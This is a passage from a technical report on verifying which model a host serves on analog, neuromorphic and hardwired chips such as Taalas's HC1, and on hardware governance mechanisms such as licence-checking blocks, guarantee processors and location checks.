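Here θ is the intended weight and θ̃ is the weight the chip ends up with. The error Δθ averages zero, and its typical size is k|θ| + b. The number k controls the part that grows with the weight, and b is a part that every weight has. For their large simulations, Feng and colleagues set b to zero, which gives

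$$\tilde{\theta} = \theta\,(1 + \sigma Z)$$

where σ is the noise level and Z is a random draw from a standard bell curve.

Suppose a column has the weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, and the inputs are 2, 1 and 3. The exact answer is 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.3. At σ = 0.15, two chips programmed from the same file might turn out like this:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model file | 0.500 | −0.300 | 0.200 | 1.30 |
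| Chip A | 0.575 | −0.255 | 0.215 | 1.54 |
| Chip B | 0.440 | −0.318 | 0.185 | 1.12 |

The typical error in the result is 0.15 × √(1.0² + 0.3² + 0.6²), or about 0.18, which is 14% of the right answer. Rounding differences between two GPUs are far smaller.

Feng and colleagues draw the errors once and keep them for a whole test, so in their simulation chip A returns 1.54 every time. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of error static. It makes each chip a slightly different copy of the model. The paper distinguishes static error from dynamic noise, which includes read noise and drift. With dynamic noise, a real chip A might return 1.53 at one reading, 1.55 at the next and something lower a week later.

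Measurements of real chips support the static part of this picture. Feng and colleagues fitted their full model to errors measured on their own flash-memory chips. The fitted distribution had a divergence of 0.003 from the measured one (zero would be a perfect match), compared with 0.246 for an unfitted bell curve.

*Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula for programming error that other researchers had fitted to a 64-core phase-change chip. By this formula, the typical error is about 1.4% of the largest weight in the column for a weight near zero, and about 5% for a weight half as large as the largest. Chowdhury and colleagues note that engineers can reduce conversion errors with more bits and better calibration, but that programming error varies from device to device and can't be controlled once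 the chip is made.

### Llama and LLaDA on 16 flash chips

Feng and colleagues also tested language models on real analog hardware, a cluster of 16 flash-memory chips. The chips performed only the multiplications by the attention and feed-forward weights (a layer's feed-forward part processes each token separately), and digital processors did everything else. Feng and colleagues warn that their diagram of the cluster is not evidence that a complete model ran on the chips. The set-up also included their fitted noise model, so the results do not measure the hardware alone.

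They compared two kinds of language model. Llama-3-8B writes from left to right and can't take back a token. LLaDA, a diffusion model of similar size, starts with a block of blanks and fills them in over many rounds, beginning with the tokens it is most confident about. The test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at a noise level of 0.15:

| Model | All digital | With analog chips | Relative loss |
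|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.748 | 0.512 | 31.6% |
| LLaDA, 64 rounds | 0.381 | 0.227 | 40.4% |
| LLaDA, 256 rounds | 0.702 | 0.628 | 10.5% |
| LLaDA, 512 rounds | 0.741 | 0.712 | 3.9% |

The diffusion model therefore has an advantage only when it runs enough rounds. Going from 256 to 512 rounds also doubled the time per answer, from 2.8 to 5.6 seconds, and roughly doubled the energy.

Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to when each model commits to a token. If noise makes Llama choose a wrong word, every later word builds on it, whereas LLaDA can leave an uncertain position blank until the surrounding text makes the right word clearer. To test this explanation, they forced a small diffusion model to fix a token either at the start or eight rounds later. The delay reduced the mismatch afterwards from 0.835 to 0.265. Drawing new errors in every round instead of keeping one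 set gave no consistent benefit, so the noise was not simply averaging out.

By one estimate, Llama-3-8B can tolerate a noise level of only 0.03 before losing 2% of its score, and LLaDA can tolerate 0.09. The cluster's noise level was five times Llama's limit. A verifier who compared the cluster's answers with those of a digital Llama would find large differences even if the host had loaded the right model.

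### Making models tolerate the noise

In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel and colleagues, most of them at IBM, retrain a language model so that it still works when its weights are slightly wrong. The original model first writes a large amount of text, up to 20 billion tokens. A copy then learns to match the original's probabilities on that text, while software disturbs the copy's weights at each step:

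$$W_{\text{noisy}} = W + \gamma \cdot \max|W| \cdot \tau$$

Here max|W| is the largest weight in the column, τ is drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, and γ is 0.02 to 0.03. The software also rounds inputs and outputs as the converters would, and clips unusually large weights so that the others can use more of the conductance range. The training uses less than 1% as many tokens as the original model's training.

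Büchel and colleagues then tested the copies in simulation, with noise based on measurements of real chips. The copies were about as accurate as digital models with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs. Karfakis and Gupta compared models under noise and found that retraining raised Phi-3-mini's average score from 72.9% to 79.7%, and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B's from 36.4% to 45.5%.

Karfakis and Gupta get most of the same improvement without any training, by rearranging the calculation:

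$$S = P W Q^{\top}, \qquad Wx = P^{\top} S\, Q(x - \mu) + W\mu$$

The array stores S, a mixed version of the weights W. The vector μ is the average input, which digital circuits subtract beforehand and account for afterwards. The matrices P and Q mix values so that no single one dominates. For example, mixing can turn (4, 0) into (2.83, 2.83), which has the same overall size but a lower peak. Lower peaks let the array use its limited range better. Digital circuits then undo the mixing, and on perfect hardware the result would be exactly the same as without these steps.

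With this method, Phi-3-mini scored 78.4% and Llama-3.2-1B scored 42.8% under the same noise. Phi-4 recovered from 27.0% to 72.2%. The method also reduced the effect of drift. Over five simulated days without reprogramming, the image-recognition models lost at most 1.7 percentage points, though a small language model lost more.

Other researchers leave the stored weights unchanged and train a small adapter to compensate. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) keeps the adapter outside the analog array. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, put the adapter on analog arrays too. They simulated Llama-3-8B with the attention weights in its first six layers on analog hardware, and scored its answers to factual questions by word overlap with the correct answers. The model scored 31.5 with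 an adapter trained without reshaping the inputs. Reshaping them to avoid extreme values raised the score to 43.9, compared with 48.4 when the simulation left out the input noise.

A third approach is to keep the most sensitive parts digital. Chowdhury and colleagues apply it to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised blocks called experts. The parts that process every token hold only about 5–6% of the weights, so they can run on digital circuits. The experts that noise affects most also run digitally, and the rest run on analog arrays.

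In *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do something similar for the attention cache. They simulated an analog cache with noise based on measurements of hundreds of chips. Across nine models, noise raised the average perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 11.06 to 33.91. Keeping the first few and the most recent tokens in digital memory brought it down to 11.95.

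*State-Dependent Hybrid Computing for Robust and Efficient LLaMA 3.2-1B Inference* (2026) describes a system that switches between analog and digital calculation while the model runs, depending on noise, text length and the model's uncertainty. In simulation, this cut a measure of computing resources used by 45% and made perplexity about 8% worse. Tests on realistic hardware are still to come.

### What "the same model" means on an analog chip

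These papers report what happens to the weights and the results. None is about verification, so the consequences for a verifier have to be inferred.

An array doesn't contain the released weights. Programming leaves an error in each conductance. In Karfakis and Gupta's method, the array is also meant to hold mixed weights, and Büchel and colleagues' method starts from a retrained file. A hash of the file sent to the chip therefore identifies the file but doesn't describe the conductances. Hashing measured conductances wouldn't solve this, because a hash needs exact bits and each measurement would differ slightly.

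A GPU has to reload its weights after losing power, which gives measured software a chance to hash them. Most of the analog designs described here use memory that keeps its contents without power, so the host may program it only once, when it installs the model. An attestation report made months later could show what software is running but provide no new evidence about the weights in the arrays. If the host reprograms the arrays to undo drift, it has to load a file again, but the new conductances will have new errors.

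Büchel and colleagues state that an analog chip's noise is "non-deterministic" and varies across chips. Even without tampering, two chips programmed from the same file therefore compute slightly different functions. Read noise also makes a single chip's output vary for the same input, so exact recomputation can't work, even if the verifier reruns the request on the chip that answered it.

Emulation fails for a related reason. Cankaya could emulate an Nvidia GPU on an ordinary processor because cards of the same product round numbers identically, so one description covers them all. Each analog chip would need its own description, which would go out of date as the conductances drifted and couldn't predict the read noise. An analog attention cache is even harder to emulate because the chip writes new entries during each conversation, with new programming errors.

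Tolerance-based checks such as DiFR require only that results be similar, so they could in principle work on analog chips. The verifier would have to learn how much the results of an analog chip running the declared model normally differ from a digital reference, and there appears to be no published test of this. The tolerance would probably have to be wide, because Büchel and colleagues' retrained models lose about as much accuracy from analog noise as digital models lose from 4-bit weights. A check loose enough to accept the declared model on an analog chip might therefore also accept a 4-bit copy on a digital chip, which DiFR can reliably detect when both machines are digital.

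Test scores are even weaker evidence. A verifier who saw only a score of 0.512 on GSM8K couldn't tell whether the service was running Llama-3-8B on noisy chips or a less capable model on a GPU.

### Watermarks and locked weights

Researchers have proposed security features for analog arrays, mainly to protect models from theft. *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays* (Rahman and Burleson, 2025) proposes adding two watermark columns to an array of memristors, devices that can be set to a resistance and keep it without power. The columns hold a fixed pattern and none of the model's weights. While the array runs, the pattern produces a characteristic current that the model's owner can check. A second feature uses a secret key to rearrange which input goes to which row, so that someone who reads the conductances doesn't know which input each row belongs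 to.

Rahman and Burleson simulated the circuits for arrays of up to 256 by 128 devices. In the largest, the features increased power use by 9.8% and delay by 5.5%, and lowered the column current by 8.8%. They used predefined weights rather than weights from a trained model because they wanted to measure the circuits' overhead, so the simulations don't show how the features affect a working model's accuracy. They also left variations in manufacturing, voltage and temperature to later work, although these matter for a watermark that has to be recognised by its current.

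Singh, Zahoor and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar*, use differences between chips as a security feature. Their design locks weights to one device as follows:

1. A voltage pulse gives each memory cell about a 50% chance of switching. Which cells switch depends partly on small manufacturing differences.
2. The owner applies a chosen set of voltages, called a challenge, and turns the resulting currents into a string of bits. This string is the key.
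3. The owner encrypts the weights with the key and sends them out along with the challenge.
4. The device repeats the first two steps to recreate the key, decrypts the weights and writes them into the same array.

A different device should produce a different key and fail to decrypt the weights. Singh and colleagues report that the same device always gave the same response, and that the measured difference between devices was 47.78%, close to the ideal of 50%. They demonstrated multiplication only on a 16-by-16 array. The evidence for the lock is also incomplete. The lock requires the same pattern of switched cells to return after the weights have overwritten it, but Singh and colleagues list variation between switching cycles among their sources of randomness and don't explain how the pattern returns despite that variation.

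Even if both features worked perfectly, they would, like the Weight Custody Manifest for GPUs, protect the model's owner without showing a customer which model ran. A watermark supports a claim about who owns an array, but its columns are separate from the model's weights, so a correct signal doesn't show what the other columns contain. A lock shows that certain encrypted weights are usable on only one device, but that device could also hold other weights, and nothing connects a particular answer to the locked ones.

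### Neuromorphic chips that learn while they run

An analog chip's weights drift unintentionally, but some neuromorphic chips are designed to change their weights, strengthening or weakening a connection according to the spikes that pass through it. Kashif and colleagues argue that existing AI rules are inadequate for such chips. They cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, as an example. In their reading, such requirements assume that a model's weights can be recorded and then stay the same.

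Kashif and colleagues consider three kinds of audit. A black-box audit sends inputs to a system and studies the outputs. A white-box audit also inspects the weights and intermediate values. An outside-the-box audit, as they call it, examines records of how the developer built and trained the model. On a chip that keeps learning, the weights may have changed by the time a black-box test is repeated, a white-box audit has nothing stable to inspect, and the training record is never complete. Kashif and colleagues conclude that audits and certificates become obsolete.

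When learning is switched on, a hash of the loaded file identifies only the starting model, because the chip's later weights depend on everything it has processed since. Hosts change ordinary hosted models by loading a new file, which can be hashed, but a learning chip can become a different model without any new file.

Kashif and colleagues are less convincing when they treat all such changes as practically impossible to record. On a digital learning chip, the weights change but are still exact numbers at every moment. Whether an outsider can read them depends on the chip's design. On an analog learning chip, the weights change and also can't be measured exactly. Kashif and colleagues present no experiment auditing either kind of chip.

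Their argument doesn't apply to NorthPole, whose weights stay fixed after start-up. They list it alongside Intel's Loihi, a chip designed for on-chip learning, and cite an IBM paper about running language models on NorthPole to support the claim that neuromorphic systems learn continuously. But they describe that experiment as using a Granite model that engineers had converted to 4-bit weights before running it.

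A NorthPole system therefore has a definite set of weights, which pass through an ordinary server on their way to the chips. In this it resembles Trainium more than Loihi, and a verifier could in principle request evidence from the server about the files it loaded. NorthPole's work is also easy to count in ordinary arithmetic operations, although Kashif and colleagues suggest otherwise when they criticise rules based on operation counts. DeBole and colleagues report that a full rack performs 115 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second.

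A chip that communicates by spikes doesn't necessarily learn as it runs. Kashif and colleagues mention NeuroBench, a set of standard tests for neuromorphic systems, which accepts networks trained in the usual way and then converted to spikes. Such a network can keep its weights fixed while it runs, so an auditor needs to know whether learning is switched on.

Kashif and colleagues propose a measurement that would help with this. Many neuromorphic chips, they say, can raise a one-bit flag whenever a learning rule changes a weight. Counting the flags over a period gives a weight-change ratio:

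$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{number of weights changed}}{\text{total number of weights}}$$

If 500 of a chip's million weights changed during the period, the ratio of changed weights to total weights would be 0.0005. A low, steady ratio would suggest a mostly frozen model, and a sudden rise would suggest learning or tampering. The operator could publish the ratio without revealing any weights.

Kashif and colleagues do not test the idea on a chip. The ratio also counts changes without measuring their size or effect, so a few large changes could matter more than many small ones. Someone would have to vouch for the flags, as with an attestation report. A ratio of zero would show only that the weights stayed the same during the period, not which model the operator had loaded at the start.

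## Chips with one model built into the silicon

HC1, a chip that the Toronto startup Taalas unveiled in February 2026, has the weights of one language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, built into its circuits. Software cannot replace these weights, whereas a chip that learns as it runs may hold different weights from one hour to the next. A chip like HC1 may still need verification, even though it has only one model to run.

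### How HC1 holds Llama

HC1 stores its weights in mask ROM, a type of read-only memory. Chip factories print circuits by shining light through patterned plates called masks. In mask ROM, the printed pattern determines the stored numbers, so the chip leaves the factory with its weights in place and keeps them without power.

Taalas has described the design only in outline. In The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, says a single transistor stores four bits and does the multiplication for them. He calls the design "fully digital", so it avoids the noise of analog arrays. If each of the 8 billion weights took one transistor, the weights would use about 15% of HC1's 53 billion transistors.

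The chip also has SRAM, a fast memory that software can rewrite. It holds the attention cache and any adapters. The customer can also change the size of the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once.

Taalas reports about 17,000 tokens per second for each user. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* compares this with about 230 on Nvidia's H200 and 1,936 on Cerebras's chips for the same model. Taalas measured its own figure, but two tests of its public chatbot partly support it. heise online reached almost 16,000 tokens per second, and CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) reports 15,000 to 16,000 on typical questions. Neither test was fully independent, because the chatbot displays its own speed.

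Taalas builds in a different model by changing two of the chip's metal layers, which contain the wiring between transistors. The chip has roughly 100 layers in total, according to Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026). Taalas says that it and the chipmaker TSMC can turn a finished set of weights into working cards in two months.

The two months apply to a new model on an existing design, and a new number format takes longer. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, guessed at a long lead time because Taalas was leaving standard 4-bit weights to its next generation of chips. Bajic similarly explains in the launch post that low-precision formats were not yet standardised when work on the first design began, so the engineers made up their own 3-bit format.

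### Later chips and the sale to AMD

In February, Taalas planned to build a mid-sized reasoning model into its HC1 design by spring. It planned to deploy a frontier model, meaning one close to the best available, on a second design, HC2, in winter. The Next Platform describes the HC1 model as a Llama 3.1 with 20 billion weights. Meta released Llama 3.1 only with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, so Bajic's description of the HC1 model as a mid-sized reasoning model is more reliable.

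Each next-generation chip is meant to hold up to 20 billion weights. A larger model would be spread across several cards, each doing part of the calculation and passing the result on. Taalas's vice president of products, Paresh Kharya, told The Next Platform that models with trillions of weights would need only a "few tens of chips". At 20 billion weights per chip, a model with one trillion weights would take 50 chips and one with two trillion would take 100, so his estimate fits only the smaller models in that range.

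Taalas has also published a comparison with Nvidia's B200 on DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights. The Next Platform guessed that Taalas used around 35 cards. The model would need about that many of the planned chips but 84 HC1 chips, so the comparison may have been a projection rather than a test of working hardware.

AMD (2026) announced on August 6 that it had agreed to buy Taalas. It plans to add Taalas's technology to its accelerator range and develop systems that combine it with its Instinct GPUs. The announcement doesn't mention HC2 or the frontier model. AMD completed the purchase on November 17, according to the Korean news outlet iNews24's report *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional.

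Futurum doubts that the HC1 line will continue in its current form and expects AMD to use the team to tailor chips to large customers' needs. Harold's *AMD buys Taalas and a very different idea about AI inference* discusses a proposal by the industry commentator Yao Jinxin to split a mixture-of-experts model between two kinds of chip. Fixed circuits would hold the experts, which contain most of the weights, and a programmable chip would handle attention and everything that changes during use. Harold expects a different split in practice but thinks the principle is sound.

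Such a system would weaken the case for skipping verification. Software could replace the parts that run on the programmable chip. Those parts process every token, so changing them would affect every answer, even though most of the weights are fixed.

### Does a one-model chip settle which model answered?

HC1 itself has no such division, so it is the best case for the argument that a one-model chip identifies its own model. The argument holds only if the chip contains the weights its maker names, in a form that still counts as that model, no adapter has changed the model's behaviour, and the answer came from the chip.

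Meta publishes the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, so anyone can hash the original file. The weights in Taalas's HC1 chip can't match that file exactly, because Taalas converted them to 3-bit and 6-bit numbers before manufacture. A verifier would have to establish that the circuits contain a faithful conversion of the published weights.

In his launch post, Bajic gives no hash of the converted weights and doesn't describe how Taalas converted them. He also doesn't explain how the 3-bit and 6-bit formats fit with the four bits per transistor he described to The Next Platform, or say whether the chip contains the base Llama 3.1 8B or Meta's instruction-tuned version. The chatbot is evidence for the instruction-tuned version, but an adapter could also make the base model behave more like a chatbot.

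The public evidence on this point consists of Taalas's own statements and the chatbot's answers. A verifier with a second HC1 could repeat a request on it, and the results might match exactly because the design is digital. But a match wouldn't show that the weights are correct, because both chips could contain the same wrong ones.

HC1's weights are coarsely quantized to a mix of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers. A 3-bit number can take 8 values and a 6-bit number 64, compared with 65,536 for the 16-bit numbers in Meta's file. The model's 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits, and would take up 6 gigabytes at 6 bits or 3 at 3 bits. HC1's total is between 3 and 6 gigabytes, but Bajic doesn't specify how many weights use each format.

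Bajic acknowledges that the model is "aggressively quantized" and somewhat lower in quality than on GPUs, but gives no test scores. heise online considers the practical effect unclear, especially on tasks more complex than simple chat. It is also unclear how the conversion affected safety behaviour. Even 4-bit rounding changed safety behaviour in Qwen2.5-3B.

HC1 therefore doesn't run the exact weights that Meta released, and it computes a slightly different function. Testing would have to show whether it behaves like Llama 3.1 8B. A statistical check that used Meta's original weights as its reference would probably reject a genuine HC1, since DiFR could detect 4-bit weights from 300 tokens. The verifier would need the converted weights as the reference to tell a genuine HC1 from a fake.

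heise online reports that HC1 can run only Llama 3.1 8B and that it accepts adapters. Both statements are correct if "Llama 3.1 8B" refers to the fixed weights, but they don't show that the chip can behave in only one way.

A rank-16 adapter for two attention weight matrices in each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers would add about 8.4 million parameters, or 0.1% of the model's 8 billion. Bajic doesn't say how large an adapter HC1 can hold or whether an outsider can find out which one is active. The host loads an adapter from a file, as it loads weights onto a GPU, so the verifier still has to check what the host loaded.

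HC1 cards are installed in ordinary servers, ten per server. Software on the server's processors, or elsewhere in the host's network, can send a request to another chip, so the answer may not come from an HC1.

The chatbot's speed is a clue to the hardware it runs on. When CNX Software asked it for a 100-page book, it produced an outline of about 1,000 tokens in 0.064 seconds, at 15,651 tokens per second. At the speeds heise online lists, an H200 would need more than four seconds for the same text and Cerebras's chips about half a second. A user who timed the answer independently could reasonably rule out an H200 running Llama 3.1 8B in the usual way.

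A very fast answer could come from a much smaller model, or from another Taalas chip with a different model built in, so speed doesn't identify the weights. A slow answer doesn't prove that the model was substituted, because the network or a queue may have caused the delay.

### Identifying the chip instead of the software

Building a model's weights into the chip makes part of the verifier's work easier. Reliably identifying an HC1 chip, for example, would also identify its base weights.

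| | Model loaded onto a GPU | Model built into HC1 |
|---|---|---|
| What determines the base weights | The file that the host loads | Two metal layers printed at the factory |
| When the base weights can change | Whenever the host loads another file | Never on the same chip |
| What the verifier has to identify | The chip, its software and every file loaded | The exact version of the chip, its software and any adapter |
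| Signed evidence described by the maker | Nvidia's report on firmware and settings | None in Taalas's launch post or on its product page |

The name "HC1" doesn't identify which version of the chip is in a machine. Taalas planned its second model for the same design, and the two versions would differ only in the wiring of two layers. To tell which version is present, the verifier needs evidence that another chip couldn't imitate. Each Nvidia GPU has its own secret key for this purpose. The HC1's built-in weights can't serve as such a key, because every chip of the same version contains the same weights.

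Bajic's launch post doesn't mention attestation, a root of trust or a checksum of the weights. Taalas's product page calls HC1 a "Technology Demonstrator" and lists its size, transistor count, power use and speed, but no security features. AMD's acquisition announcement doesn't mention attestation. If an HC1 server used AMD processors with a TEE, the processors could attest the server's software, but the verifier would still have to trust that software to recognise the right chip and send the request to it.

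Even if the chip signed a report showing that it was genuine and of a certain version, the verifier would have to rely on the manufacturer to say which weights that version contains.

### Weights that nobody can swap or patch

Fixed weights prevent a host from replacing the base weights by loading another file. A GPU host can do this in minutes, perhaps just after an inspection, but an HC1 host would have to install different chips or send requests elsewhere. If an auditor has established which weights a chip contains, that finding remains valid for as long as the chip is in use.

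The same permanence is a problem when an audit finds a flaw in the model. The developer of an ordinary model can train a corrected version and distribute a new file, but correcting the base weights of a hardwired model requires new chips. Producing them would take at least the two months that Taalas quotes, and replacing the cards would take additional time. The Next Platform suggests that a customer might order a few hundred thousand to a few million chips for one model, so replacing them could take a lot of work.

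The expense may still be small compared with the cost of training. Kharya says training a model costs 100 times as much as having a reasonable number of chips made for it. By that estimate, chips for a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $10 million. The estimate comes from the seller, and The Next Platform doesn't say how many chips count as a reasonable number.

In the meantime, the host could try to correct the model's behaviour with an adapter, a system prompt or a filter on its answers. All three are software, so the host could remove them and the flawed behaviour would return. A regulator that approved the chip only for use with a safety adapter would therefore have to check that the adapter was loaded whenever the model answered.

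## On-chip governance and workload classification

On-chip governance uses hardware features that measure, report or limit a chip's use. It is meant to assure a regulator who approved a chip on certain conditions that those conditions still hold after inspectors leave. Workload classification infers what kind of computation a chip is doing from signals such as its power draw. Researchers have developed both mainly to enforce export controls and limits on training large models, so most of the work does not identify which model produced an answer.

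### Four questions about a chip

Hardware can provide evidence of where a chip is, how much it has computed, what kind of work it did and which model it ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 published mechanisms by how close they are to use. The ratings, from most to least ready, are "currently deployable", "near-term" (needs engineering work but no basic research), "requires R&D" and "speculative".

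| Question | Closest mechanisms | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the chip? | Timed signals to known servers | Near-term in software, R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
| How much has it computed? | On-chip operation counting | R&D |
| What kind of work did it do? | Workload classification | Deployable with a cooperative operator, near-term against a dishonest one |
| Which model did it run? | Attestation from a TEE, or a separate guarantee processor | R&D |

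Most of the 20 mechanisms address one of the first three questions or control who can obtain chips and computing time. Complete answers to those three questions would not identify the model. A chip in an approved data centre that performed a known number of operations, all of them inference, could have run any of thousands of models. For example, Llama 3.1 8B and a copy retrained to ignore its safety rules need the same number of operations per token.

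Location is the easiest of the four to check. A server in a known place sends the chip a nonce, as in attestation, and measures the time t until the signed reply arrives. Because nothing travels faster than light, the distance d to the chip has an upper limit:

$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}$$

Here c is the speed of light, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Ansari cites an estimate of under $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are more cautious in *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026). They consider such a system, backed by physical inspections, the most feasible option, at a "non-trivial cost". The system would produce leads on smuggled chips, but they think its shortcomings have received too little attention. The Chip Security Act, introduced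 in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on export-controlled chips. CSET's report still treated such a requirement as an open choice for policymakers.

The check works the same way whatever the chip computes, as long as the chip has a secret key. UPMEM's memory modules have no protected place to store a key, and Taalas has not described one for its HC1 chip.

### Rules based on operation counts

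Governments have used training compute as a rough measure of risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Both thresholds concern training, so they don't help a verifier tell which model a host is serving.

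US export rule 3A090 looks at a chip's speed instead. Its October 2023 version defines "total processing performance" as

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times M \times b$$

where M is the chip's peak rate in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second and b is the number of bits in each operation. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put Nvidia's H100 at 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 990 trillion multiply-and-add steps. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 990 × 8 = 15,840, well above the rule's main threshold of 4,800.

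The rule explicitly covers in-memory processors. However, it applies to chips with "digital processing units", so it is unclear how it applies to an analog array that multiplies by adding up currents.

An equivalent operation count is still possible for such an array. Each use of a 512-by-512 array equals 262,144 multiply-and-add steps, so the total is that number multiplied by the number of uses. Counting is easier still on HC1, where each token takes about 16 billion operations, two for each of the 8 billion weights.

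Spiking chips are a harder case because how much they compute depends on the input, so a capable system may perform few operations. Kashif and colleagues conclude that compute thresholds do not apply to neuromorphic hardware. This objection is fair for chips that compute with spikes, but not for NorthPole.

### Three designs for metering and licensing

**Licence-checking blocks.** Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of tiny security circuits across a chip. Each block performs a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops unless it has a current licence. It works as follows:

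1. When the chip powers up, the block's usage allowance is zero. The block generates a random number.
2. The chip's owner sends the number to an authoriser, such as a regulator, which signs a licence valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and raises its allowance.
4. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working.

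Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks of this size would use 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari repeats these figures but doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against physical attacks. Smartcards and payment terminals have needed considerable extra circuitry for such protection. Petrie relies instead on the large number of blocks, since an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip.

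Ansari classes the design as both a way of metering computation and an off-switch. It is much better suited to use as an off-switch. The allowance limits how much the chip can compute, but Petrie doesn't describe any report of what the chip used the allowance for.

**A guarantee processor.** *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the second design, FlexHEG, which seals each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a small, open-source processor. This guarantee processor checks the chip's work against a rule and signs a statement of the result, so the owner doesn't have to reveal the work itself. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also disable the AI chip permanently.

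In the strongest version, all data and instructions for the AI chip pass through a component called the interlock, where the guarantee processor can read them. Petrie and Aarne say this arrangement can treat the AI chip as a "black box". They suggest putting the interlock in the network card, which a third party could replace without the chipmaker's help.

They also explain how to count the operations behind a model trained on many chips. Every interlock keeps a log with a separate entry for each chip whose work has influenced its data, and sends this log along with any data that leaves. On receiving a log, it updates each entry n to the higher of the two values:

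$$n_i \leftarrow \max(n_i,\ n_i^{\text{received}}), \qquad N = \sum_i n_i$$

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, B's count would be 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. A log with a separate entry for each chip gives the correct total of 3,000. Such a log would take up about 30 megabytes for a million chips.

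FlexHEG is also the only one of the three designs that addresses which model ran. Petrie and colleagues describe "controlled deployment", in which a developer encrypts a model so that only approved devices can run it, with its safeguards in place. An interlock could in principle also identify the weights as they entered the chip. A verifier would still need a signed link between the model and the answer, as with the Weight Custody Manifest.

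Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses and data sent to other chips. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND to adapt these counters and add circuits that enforce a licensed maximum. This would be the cheapest design because the counters already exist. Ansari considers it the weakest against a dishonest operator, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware. He therefore suggests using counters for domestic rules with cooperative cloud companies, and enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements.

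### Whether the designs fit other chips

The three designs make different assumptions about a chip. The table infers from those assumptions how well each would suit the less conventional kinds.

| Design | What it assumes | Digital PIM | Analog in-memory | HC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence blocks | Digital logic that the chip can't do without | Fits | Fits only in the digital circuits around the arrays | Fits, if added before manufacture |
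| Guarantee processor | One path for data and, for counting, memory that empties without power | Depends on where the data path runs | One path is possible, but the arrays keep their contents | One path is possible, but the base weights never cross it |
| Performance counters | Operations that the chip can count | Fits, with counters in each memory processor | Can count uses of an array, not single multiplications | Fits, since tokens give the count |

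Licence blocks place the fewest requirements on the chip. Even an analog chip has digital converters and routing circuits, and a block that controlled one of these could stop the whole chip. Petrie suggests placing some blocks in the logic layer of a memory stack, where they would be hard to reach, so licence blocks are also compatible with PIM. A licence for an HC1 chip would in effect be a licence for one base model, but not for any particular adapter.

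The guarantee processor depends least on how a chip calculates, as long as all data passes through one point. NorthPole nearly meets this condition, since only inputs and outputs cross the chip's edge during inference. UPMEM's modules don't, because they exchange data with the server's processor over the memory bus. An interlock in the server's network card would monitor data entering the server but not what the processor then sent to memory.

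Petrie and Aarne discuss processing-in-memory (PIM) as a place to put the guarantee processor. Future memory chips with built-in processors could inspect a GPU's data directly and recheck some of its calculations. If those processors ran the model, something else would have to check them.

Petrie and Aarne's operation count starts by switching every chip off and on again to erase stored data, so that no earlier work escapes the count. This does not erase many analog arrays, which keep their weights without power, so the count could restart at zero while the results of earlier computation remained in the array. HC1 also keeps its base weights without power, but nobody can store new results in them.

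The guarantee processor's other checks are harder on analog hardware too. Recomputing a random part of each result would require a tolerance for noise, and hashing snapshots of the chip's memory isn't possible with conductances. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that checking would be difficult if hidden internal state affected the results. Conductance drift and weights that change through on-chip learning are both examples of such state.

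### Recognising the kind of work

During inference, a chip only runs the model forward. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then an update to the weights. The update is the clearest sign of training in a GPU's power draw, according to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026).

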